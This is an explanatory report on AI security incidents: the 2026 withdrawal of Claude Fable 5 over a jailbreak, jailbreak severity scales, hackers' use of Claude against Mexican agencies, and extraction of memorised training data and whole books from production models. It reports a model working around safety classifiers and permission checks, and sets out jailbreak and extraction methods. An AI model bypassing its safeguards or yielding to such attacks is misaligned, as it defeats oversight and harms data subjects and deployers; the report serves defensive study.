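Rules in the system prompt also help somewhat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, reports that the safety instructions on Claude's own website improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. The same document also gives reasons not to rely on such rules alone. Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. A bot that can issue any refund might therefore believe a customer who claims to be the store manager. In rare cases during Anthropic's internal use, Mythos 5.1 also worked around safety classifiers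 or broken permission checks to finish a task.

Narrow tool permissions limit the damage such a mistake can do. If the bot's access key lets it read orders but not change them, a jailbroken bot can't issue a refund. The evidence comes from incidents and from how the software works, not from trials like Anthropic's. For example, De Ceukelaire's deceptive emails would have failed if the transcript tool had sent transcripts only to the address on the customer's account, whatever the model had been told.

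Where a bot does need to change something, ordinary code can check the change, as the British shop's checkout reportedly did with the invented discount code. Such checks are easy to test. A tester can check a $50 refund limit by requesting $50 and then $50.01, and rewording the second request doesn't change the result. A filter has no such clear test, because even hundreds of blocked attacks only put an upper limit on its failure rate. Code can have gaps too, as Eurostar's signature check did, but a tester who finds one can reproduce it and confirm the repair.

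The same approach protects customers' records if the software identifies the customer by their login, never by what they say in the chat. It does not protect records used in fine-tuning, because the model may repeat them without querying the database.

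## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and switched it off for every customer three days later. The US government had heard of a jailbreak and ordered the company to keep the model from foreign nationals. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a stricter filter. Businesses that had built on it were without it for more than 18 days, even if nobody had attacked their systems.

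### Three days on the market

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day. Fable 5 was open to the public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever put on a model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anyone who got past Fable 5's filters might therefore gain access to abilities that Anthropic had meant for trusted defenders.

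Researchers at Amazon appeared to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to Anthropic, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Tom's Hardware notes that Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing.

The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials shortly afterwards, and that President Trump approved the restrictions. Amazon did not confirm that it had tested the model, saying only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, later declined in a congressional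 hearing to confirm or deny the Journal's report about Jassy.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on June 12, after several calls between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Americans could still have used both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

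The law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish the order at the time. Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description and on reporters who had seen the letter.

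Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington to negotiate. On June 26 the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What Amazon's test could show

In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. A senior White House official told Politico, in remarks quoted by the privacy association IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. He also denied any link to the company's earlier disputes with the government. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic was already on a Pentagon blacklist.

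A source familiar with Anthropic gave Fortune (2026) a different account, saying that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true, because hours of calls can end in a 90-minute deadline. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much the bypass proved.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called the jailbreak narrow. Anthropic said that the demonstration had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The statement did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic first described on June 30.

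By then Anthropic had compared models, and those that found the same vulnerabilities included Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If a Chinese model can do this work, withholding Fable 5 would not keep the capability from Chinese military intelligence. But officials had already heard the argument about other models by phone and, according to Fortune (2026), still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

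Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has advised the US government on export controls, read the paper after Anthropic shared it. She told the Washington Examiner that Amazon's researchers had tested known vulnerabilities and code in which they had planted flaws. They reported no new flaw in real software. Moussouris considered the order an overreaction based on a misreading of the paper. She argued that defenders need models to find flaws and write tests for repairs in this way, and that nobody can block this without making the models worse at it.

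Her description weakens the government's case, but it also limits what Anthropic's comparison can prove. A published flaw is easier to find, partly because a model may have read about it in training. The comparison shows that weaker models could pass Amazon's test, but not what undiscovered flaws Fable 5 could find with the same bypass, which was the ability officials had reason to fear. A more useful experiment would apply the bypass to code in which weaker models had looked for flaws and found none. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the evidence it published covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

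Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no provider could launch a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has such gaps. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof that supports this. The NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published it in June 2026, and it shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A government therefore can't reasonably demand a model without jailbreaks. It can still demand that they be hard to find or give access to little, since the proof shows only that successful prompts exist, not how much effort it takes to find them.

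The eventual remedy was a retrained classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, roughly the drawback Moussouris had predicted. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That conclusion is awkward for the department, which had ordered the recall, but the wording is Anthropic's paraphrase.

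### The theft of Mexican government data

Officials had some reason to take jailbreaks seriously. Earlier in 2026, hackers used Claude to help steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies. The account in the Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* is based on a report by Gambit Security, the Israeli company that discovered the breach. The hackers took 195 million identities from nine government systems, including tax, vehicle, birth and property records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the count presumably includes duplicates or the dead.

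Claude refused at first, and also refused to help the hackers hide their tracks. It eventually complied over the course of more than 1,000 prompts. Anthropic later banned the accounts.

ChatGPT's role is less clear. Gambit says the hackers turned to it when Claude caused them problems. OpenAI said its models had refused the same group's attempts to break its usage rules. Both may be true if some of the requests looked harmless, as a request to sort data might. The report also does not establish how far the hackers would have got without a chatbot. Gambit's chief executive, Curtis Simpson, said that AI brings the cost of sophistication close to zero, but Gambit sells security and so has a commercial interest in alarming people.

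The theft is better evidence for the officials' general worry than for the order against Fable 5. The hackers used models released before Fable 5, and the victims were people in government databases who may never have used a chatbot.

### What it means to depend on a provider

The letter arrived late on Friday evening, European time. A French retailer whose website ran an assistant on Fable 5 would have lost that assistant because of a test by Amazon's researchers that was unrelated to shopping. Perfect filters on the retailer's side would not have prevented the loss.

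Some companies may not have known they were affected. Greenberg Traurig warns that software that automatically adopts a provider's newest model could have moved a business onto Fable 5 on Tuesday and left it without a working assistant on Friday. The firm advises companies to check aliases, routing rules and fallback options for the model, and to ask whether an intermediary supplier could still be sending requests to it.

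Deployers would have found it hardly any easier than Anthropic to separate customers by nationality. Greenberg Traurig points out that export rules can apply when a foreign employee uses a controlled model through a company's internal tools. The same problem arises with every visitor to a public chatbot, and few shops would ask for proof of nationality before answering routine questions.

The obvious replacement was Claude Opus 4.8, which already handled the requests that Fable 5's filters blocked. Greenberg Traurig cautions that before switching, a company may have to check its promises to customers, data-handling restrictions, validation procedures and industry rules. The company should also record when access to Fable 5 stopped and which model replaced it.

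The shop also needs to repeat its security tests, because the substitute model may be easier to jailbreak or may follow the old system prompt less closely. Limits in the shop's own software carry over unchanged.

A deployer can prepare for losing a model by specifying a fixed version instead of "the latest" and by testing a backup model in advance. In June, another Anthropic model would have been enough, because the order covered only two of the company's models. An order against the whole company, or a long technical failure, would have required another provider. For a shop, the cheapest substitute may be a page of fixed answers and a telephone number.

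Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first and promised to restore access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

As another condition of using Fable 5, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. The company admits that this policy causes it problems with customers. A deployer has to decide whether it can accept Anthropic storing its customers' conversations for that long, and check whether its privacy notice tells them so.

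### Two ways to rate a jailbreak

Officials and Anthropic had argued without an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

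The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a second scale in November. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents version 1.0 as preliminary and invites comments until December 21, 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains the scoring and reports that the Forum advises against relying on the scale in the meantime.

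| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Capability gain; a zero ends the scoring | Capability gain, from 0 to 3; acts as both floor and ceiling for the other scores |
| For how many tasks does it work? | Breadth; zero if it works on only one vulnerability | Capability scope; 0 for one action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
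| How much work turns it into an attack? | Ease of weaponisation; higher if the user needs less skill with language models | Ease of deployment; 3 if a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | Discoverability; zero if it took months of specialist work and stays confidential | Ease of discovery; 3 if anyone can look it up |
| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

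On Anthropic's scale, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, then can use judgement to raise that level but never to lower it. The assessor might raise it if the jailbreak exploits something that will take a long time to repair, or if it becomes worse in combination with other known flaws.

The scale treats skill at hacking and skill at prompting separately. A jailbreak whose output helps even an expert hacker, but which takes great experience with language models to use, would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponisation. If most of its output is wrong and only an expert can pick out the useful part, the capability gain falls.

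*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while getting a model to reproduce a harmless database-attack example from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Amazon's finding would also rate CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report. If so, Anthropic had proposed a scale that treats the jailbreak that led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 as minor. Resilient Cyber warns that any scale run by the companies whose models it rates will be hard to make credible, and suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP. Still, there are good reasons to give capability gain so much weight, and Amazon, whose researchers reported the bypass, contributed to the Forum's version of the scale.

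Neither scale would probably have settled the argument in June. Officials believed the bypass gave access to dangerous new abilities and Anthropic believed it did not, so they would have entered different numbers in the first row. They would at least have seen which number they disagreed about and what experiment might decide it. The Frontier Model Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, which matters more for such a scale than the number of levels.

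### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates its scale with a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

In the first hypothetical case, the jailbreak happens in December 2021, when no other tool can find Log4Shell. The capability gain is large and might earn the maximum of 4, which is for expert-level output with severe consequences if misused. The assessor then scores the remaining three axes. If the technique finds only this one vulnerability, it scores zero for breadth, and the total may understate the danger. The assessor can correct for that by raising the level, since the listed grounds for doing so include a critical flaw in widely deployed software that is new and hard to discover.

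If someone uses the same jailbreak today and the model does exactly what it did in the first case, the capability gain is zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Scoring stops there, and the result is CJS-0 even if the technique is widely available online and works on the first attempt.

The Forum's baseline moves in the same way. Tom's Hardware gives the example of getting a model to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Attackers can already buy that service on the black market, so the jailbreak scores nothing for capability gain unless the model does better than the service they can buy.

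This is a sensible way for providers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it measures what the jailbreak adds, not how much harm the attack does. A company that never repaired its logging software would suffer just as much from Log4Shell today as in 2021. The baseline also depends on the least careful provider. If one company releases a model that finds a certain kind of flaw for anyone, jailbreaks that get other models to do the same immediately stop counting as a capability gain, even though those models are no safer.

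### A shop bot that writes free code

Reddit users hoped to make Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, write computer programs. If a jailbreak let anyone do this with the right wording, an attacker would gain nothing, because free chatbots write ordinary programs too. The jailbreak would score zero on the first axis of Anthropic's scale, which is enough to rate it CJS-0. It would score high on the other axes because it works for many kinds of programs, takes no skill and could become public through a single viral post.

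The retailer nevertheless pays for every answer. A rough estimate of the damage needs three numbers:

monthly loss = attempts × share that succeed × average cost of a success

If strangers send the retailer's bot 30,000 coding requests a month and it answers 90% of them at a cost of three cents each, the retailer loses $810 a month. The loss doesn't depend on capability gain. If anything, the existence of other tools increases the loss, because people use the shop's bot to avoid paying for a similar service.

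Suppose the bot also has a refund tool, and customers try 400 times a month to talk it into refunds they aren't owed. If 5% of the attempts succeed and the average refund is $150, the shop loses $3,000 a month. The cyber scales would rate this at zero too, because talking a bot into a refund teaches a customer nothing about breaking into computers. Neither scale is meant to measure a shop's losses, and the Forum stresses that a zero does not make a jailbreak harmless. It leaves such cases to companies' usual policies and security ratings.

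Resilient Cyber argues that a severity score should eventually account for which systems a jailbroken model can reach, what data it can read and what it can do without anyone's approval. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft similarly wants companies to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique used.

Ordinary software security has already faced this problem with its standard score, CVSS, which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 without regard to whether attackers are using it or whether the affected computer is connected to the internet. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA has stopped basing federal agencies' repair deadlines on that score and now uses a decision method that considers such circumstances. Resilient Cyber also predicts that most organisations will not add their own context to a jailbreak score, because most never did so for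 CVSS.

The retailer has fairly little work to do. It can list what the bot can do, estimate the three numbers for each item and start with the largest loss. In the example, the largest loss comes from the refund tool. A $50 cap in the shop's own software would cut that monthly loss from $3,000 to at most $1,000 if the number of successful attempts stayed the same.

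## Training data extracted from ChatGPT, 2023

Until 2020, researchers had extracted training data mainly from small models built for academic experiments. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) extracted it from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. They generated 600,000 samples and looked for those to which the model gave suspiciously high probabilities. Because GPT-2 also gave high probabilities to a single phrase repeated over and over, they compared probability with other measures, such as how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the text. A repeated phrase shrinks far more than a postal address. They selected 1,800 candidates and, with OpenAI's help in checking the training data, identified 604 memorised texts. Of these, 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. The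 study appeared at a security conference in 2021.

### What came out of ChatGPT

GPT-2 was a research model with no chat training. In 2023 several of the same researchers tested ChatGPT, which, according to OpenAI, 100 million people used every week. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that an odd input made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot. It then often produced nonsense, but a small part of the output was word-for-word training data.

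The researchers spent $200 on queries to gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model that OpenAI sold to developers. Their first paper reports more than 10,000 distinct memorised texts. The conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171, at less than a cent each. The longest text was over 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service. Others included all of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", paragraphs from novels, computer code, and an email signature with someone's contact details.

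More than 93% of the texts came out only once, which suggests that many more remained, since a small pool would have produced more repeats. A statistical method based on this idea put the total at at least 1.5 million memorised sequences of 50 tokens. The researchers thought the true total might be hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text, assuming that further queries to ChatGPT would have kept producing new text at the rate they had seen with an open model.

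The two versions of the study give different figures for personal data. The first reports it in 16.9% of the roughly 15,000 outputs tested. That figure covers names, birthdays, postal addresses, social-media accounts, phone numbers and email addresses, but only if the same details also appeared in a large collection of web text. The second reports phone numbers or email addresses in 9.5% of 15,309 outputs, based on pattern-matching software. Both figures describe outputs from the attack, so they don't show how often personal data would appear in an ordinary conversation.

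OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers needed another way to distinguish memorised text from invented text. They combined four public training sets into nine terabytes of web text and indexed it for fast searching. They counted an output as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row, about 38 words, matched the collection exactly. They chose that length after comparing one large training set with news articles written after it. Apart from quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

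This check misses much of the memorised text. When the researchers searched Google by hand for passages from 494 outputs, they found memorised text in 150, whereas comparison with the collection had found it in only 70. Both methods can identify only text on the public web. This limits the harm the researchers demonstrated, since anyone could have looked up the same details, although a phone number posted for one purpose can still cause trouble when a chatbot gives it to a stranger. But ChatGPT could also have output private or licensed text from OpenAI's training data without the researchers knowing.

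*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team's blog post, gives the dates of the discovery and disclosure. One of the researchers noticed the odd behaviour on July 11, 2023, but the team did not recognise the output as training data until July 31. Other people found the same trick in early August but, according to the first paper, did not realise that the text was training data. The team sent OpenAI a draft on August 30, allowed the customary 90 days for a fix and published on November 28; the trick no longer works.

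### What chat training hides

The researchers also tried prompting ChatGPT with random snippets from Wikipedia, a simpler attack that works well on open models. Only 0.02% of the tokens ChatGPT produced belonged to memorised sequences. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a sibling model without conversational training, the share was about 0.85%, some 40 times as high. ChatGPT might have memorised very little, or it might have memorised a great deal and learned during chat training not to output it.

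The researchers took the 1,000 longest texts they had extracted from ChatGPT, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked it to continue. It produced the exact ending in 3.5% of cases, while the sibling model did so in 75%. ChatGPT must have memorised even the texts it failed to complete, because it had produced all of them before. The sibling's success also suggests that both models had memorised the texts in pre-training and that later training had not erased them. Neither percentage is a rate for training data in general, because the researchers chose texts they knew ChatGPT had memorised.

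The study's main finding is that chat training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. In its blog post, the team therefore distinguishes between an exploit, a particular way to attack a system, and the weakness that makes the attack possible. A provider can filter out an odd input or train the model to refuse it, but the memorised text stays in the weights, and a different input may bring it out.

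The conference version gives good evidence for this. Its researchers used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train away the models' chat behaviour, then prompted them with Wikipedia snippets again. The share of gpt-3.5-turbo's outputs containing memorised text rose from 0.29% before fine-tuning to 23.73% afterwards, and the recovered text did not overlap with the fine-tuning data. The odd input had not worked on GPT-4, so anyone who tested the model with only that attack would have concluded that it was safe, but fine-tuning raised its share from 0.97% to 20.46%.

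A customer typing into a shop's chat window can't fine-tune the model behind it, so the second attack is open only to people with a developer account. The blog post recommends testing the base model, the chat model and the finished product, but a shop that rents its model can test only the finished product. Chat training may hide memorized training data there, so the shop has to ask its provider about the base model.

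### Fifty tokens in, fifty tokens out

Researchers use two definitions of memorisation that are easy to confuse. Nasr and colleagues call a training text *extractable* if somebody without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model output it exactly. They call it *discoverable* if the model continues the text correctly from its own opening. If *a* is the opening and *b* the continuation, a text is discoverable when

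model's output for *a* = *b*

The usual test measures the second kind. The tester gives the model 50 tokens of training text and checks whether it produces exactly the next 50. Some researchers use other lengths. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), for example, gives the model 32 tokens and checks the next 32.

The test takes much less computation than an attack, but it finds somewhat different texts. Nasr's team compared the two on GPT-Neo, an open model with six billion weights. The test had found 5,010 memorised texts in the sample. An attack that produced several hundred billion tokens recovered 1,799 of these, or about 36%, plus 618 that the test had missed. A tester with the training data can therefore find far more memorised texts than an attacker is likely to, but will still miss some.

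The test usually uses greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token. The same prompt then always gives the same answer, and each text either passes or fails. Chatbots normally choose among the likely tokens at random, so repeating a prompt gives different answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) replaced the pass-or-fail result with the probability of extracting the text.

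Let *q* be the probability that one query yields the exact continuation. A tester doesn't have to estimate it by asking thousands of times. One pass through the text gives the model's probability for each correct token, given the tokens before it, and multiplying these gives *q*:

*q* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*₅₀

The formula for repeated jailbreak attempts applies here too: *n* independent queries yield the text at least once with probability *p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. Solving for *n* gives

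*n* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *q*)

For *q* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.9, this is −2.303 ÷ −0.01005, or about 230 queries. A text that comes out once in a hundred tries is thus fairly easy to extract if the attacker can recognise it. Hayes and colleagues point out that attackers can often check a phone number or a credit card number by other means, which lets them pick out the correct one from many wrong answers.

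Greedy decoding misses many such texts because it always picks the most probable token, and a single wrong pick can change the rest of the output. Suppose a model has memorised a passage almost perfectly, but at one point gives the correct word a probability of 40% and a wrong word 45%. Greedy decoding always picks the wrong word, so it never produces the passage, while random sampling produces it about 40% of the time. Hayes and colleagues found an example in Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights. The correct token was the most probable one for each of the first 36 tokens, but only the second most probable for the 37th. Greedy decoding went wrong there, although sampling would have produced the whole passage with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six tries.

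The researchers compared greedy decoding with sampling on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were part of Pythia's training data. For the model with 2.8 billion weights, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails, while sampling could eventually extract 9.04%. For the 12-billion model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. To check whether the models were producing the text by chance over many tries, the researchers repeated the measurement with emails that were not in the training data. For 0.3% of these unseen emails, the smaller model had a 90% chance of producing the continuation within 500,000 queries, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

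Greedy testing can also overstate the risk, since it counts a text as extracted even if a user would need many queries to see it. With the smaller model, it took more than 17 queries per text before the number of texts with an even chance of appearing matched the number greedy decoding had found. Limiting each user's queries therefore gives some protection. The choice of test can also change which model appears to leak more. Greedy decoding made Pythia 1B look leakier than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but the probabilistic measure reversed the order.

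A deployer that rents its model may not be able to see the token probabilities, in which case it has to estimate *q* by querying the model repeatedly. This works only for texts the model outputs fairly often. If *q* is 0.001, 300 queries have a 74% chance of missing the text, but an attacker who sends 10,000 will almost certainly get it.

Requiring an exact match lowers the count too, because a passage with one changed comma doesn't count. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) allowed small differences and found more passages extracted from books, with a marked increase for the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion weights).

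### Size, repetition and the length of the prompt

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured what makes a model memorise more. They tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to six billion weights on passages with widely varying numbers of copies in the training data. This made heavily repeated text much more common in the test than in the training data. The percentages they reported are therefore useful for comparison but don't show how much of its training data a model has memorised.

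Larger models memorised more, with each tenfold increase in size adding about 19 percentage points to the share of passages a model could complete. Larger models are also better at predicting unseen text, so the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had a different training set. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Better prediction therefore explains only a small part of the result.

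The share of passages that the models could complete also rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, so going from five copies to 50 added about as much as going from 50 to 500. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) instead measured how often models generate a text. On average, text that appeared ten times in the training data came out about 1,000 times as often as text that appeared once.

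A provider can also create repetition by training on the same data several times. Nasr's team suspected that OpenAI had done this with ChatGPT, because long training lets a smaller, cheaper model perform well and good web text is limited. They had no access to OpenAI's records, but their attack recovered more from open models trained more times on the same data.

Longer prompts also extracted more memorised text. The six-billion-weight model completed 33% of the test passages with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. The longer prompts only reveal text the model has already memorised. Carlini and colleagues suggest that companies could reduce extraction by limiting prompt length. A fairly low limit would probably be enough for a shop's bot, though customers who paste in a long email would notice it.

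### Removing duplicates

Since repetition increases memorisation, a provider can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates before training. The same study compared 1.5-billion-weight models trained on web text with and without this step. The ordinary model had memorised 3.6% of passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, while a model trained after repeated 50-token strings were deleted had memorised 1.2%. Removing duplicates did not help for passages with more than about 100 copies. The researchers suspected that the software had missed some copies, as any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will.

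Nasr's team found a much smaller benefit in the Pythia models, which come in versions trained with and without duplicate text. For the 1.4-billion-weight model, removing duplicates lowered the estimated number of extractable sequences by about 5%, from 4.37 million to 4.15 million. For the 6.9-billion-weight model it made practically no difference. In both cases the share of output that came from memorised text rose. The team blamed a coarse method of removing duplicates. If software deletes only whole-page copies, for instance, a phone number at the bottom of 1,000 different pages will still appear 1,000 times.

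These results are compatible if the benefit of deduplication depends on how thoroughly the provider looks for copies. A deployer therefore learns little from a provider's statement that it has "deduplicated" its data unless the provider also says whether it compared whole documents or short passages.

Even perfect deduplication would leave one copy of every passage. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested GPT-Neo 1.3B on 1,000 passages that appeared only once in its training data. They generated 20 continuations for each passage and kept the most probable. Depending on the sampling method, between 39% and 51% of these matched the original text exactly. The passages came from a benchmark for extraction attacks, so the rate for ordinary text that appears once is probably much lower, and Carlini and colleagues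 found that models rarely memorise such text. Still, the result shows that text can be extracted even if it appears only once. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that deduplication can't make it safe to train on bank passwords or medical records, which should not be in the data at all.

### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are now several years old. Later work largely confirms the three causes, though mainly for open models, where outsiders can find out a model's size and search its training data. *Shared Path* (2025) tested multilingual models with prompts of 35, 85 and 135 tokens. Longer prompts generally brought out more memorised text, and larger models generally memorised more. The largest mT5 model was an exception and memorised less, which the researchers tentatively attributed to instability.

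*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) trained Llama 3.2 models with one billion and three billion weights under the same conditions, and the smaller model memorised less. Both were much better at continuing a repeated excerpt from its beginning than from a random point inside it. A test that starts in the middle of a document may therefore find little memorised text even if the model can reproduce the opening.

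Newer evidence also suggests that chat training hides memorised text. *Fine Tuning LLMs to Expand on Summaries Unearths Pretraining Texts*, a newsletter article, describes researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to write paragraphs from plot summaries. The models then reproduced long passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data. All three are much newer than the 2023 ChatGPT model, though OpenAI and Google have since replaced theirs.

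The text that Nasr's team recovered from ChatGPT came from pre-training, but models can also leak data from later stages of training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that open models reproduced examples used to train them to follow instructions and behave well, word for word or nearly so. The researchers could confirm this only because the models' makers had published the examples.

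A deployer that fine-tunes a model on its own customer chats can make the same check, because it has the chats. It can prompt the model with the opening of each chat and compare the answer with what the customer wrote. A 50-token match is far too long a requirement for personal details, since a phone number takes up only a few tokens. When Hayes and colleagues tested phone numbers, they used the text before each number as the prompt and the number itself as the target.

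## Whole books extracted from four production models, 2025

The longest text that Nasr's team extracted from ChatGPT in 2023 was a little over 4,000 characters, about two pages of a novel. In August and September 2025, researchers at Stanford and Yale tried to extract whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*). Developers could pay to use all four models at the time, with the providers' refusal training and filters in place.

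The researchers gave each model a few words from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If the answer closely matched the real text, they kept asking for more until the model refused, signaled the end of the book or reached a set number of requests. They supplied no more of the book. Gemini and Grok continued on a plain request, although the researchers later had to get around a Gemini filter against reciting copyrighted text. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a known jailbreak. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the jailbreak took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

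### Counting only long matches

The usual test, which looks for 50 matching tokens, says little about how much of a book has come out. Since exact matching would be too strict for a whole book, Ahmed and colleagues used a measure called near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = words matched in long blocks ÷ words in the whole book

Their software finds every passage that matches the book word for word, joins neighbouring passages separated by only a few words, and then drops any block with fewer than 100 matching words. For example, two 70-word matches with a three-word change between them become one 140-word block, which is kept, but if 30 words separate them, both are dropped.

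If a model's output contains matching blocks of 30,000, 500 and 60 words from an 80,000-word book, the 60-word block is too short to count, so the recall is 30,500 ÷ 80,000, or 38%. The measure also ignores passages that appear in the wrong order, and text that reuses the book's characters and plot in new words. All four models produced thousands of words of such text, which may matter in court because copyright protects more than exact wording.

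### Harry Potter and twelve other books

| Model | First request | Near-verbatim recall of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Longest matching block | Cost of the requests to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Refused until jailbroken | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | Complied | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
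| GPT-4.1 | Refused until jailbroken | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading these results as a ranking. Each row describes a single run, with settings they had tuned to that model. Other settings gave very different results for Gemini. GPT-4.1's figure mostly reflects its refusal at the end of the first chapter. A more persistent procedure, which also supplied more of each book's text, recovered more from GPT-4.1. A fair comparison would need many more books and the same conditions for every model.

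Small percentages can still mean a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced is about 3,700.

Harry Potter was also an unusually easy target. The team chose most of its thirteen books because earlier research had found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, had memorised them heavily. Even so, most runs on the eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. Claude reproduced nearly all of Harry Potter, *1984*, and two books whose copyright has expired, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. None of the models got past the opening test with *The Duchess War*, a romance from 2012. The results therefore show that providers' safeguards can fail badly for some famous books, but provide little evidence about an average one.

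### Which of the models remain

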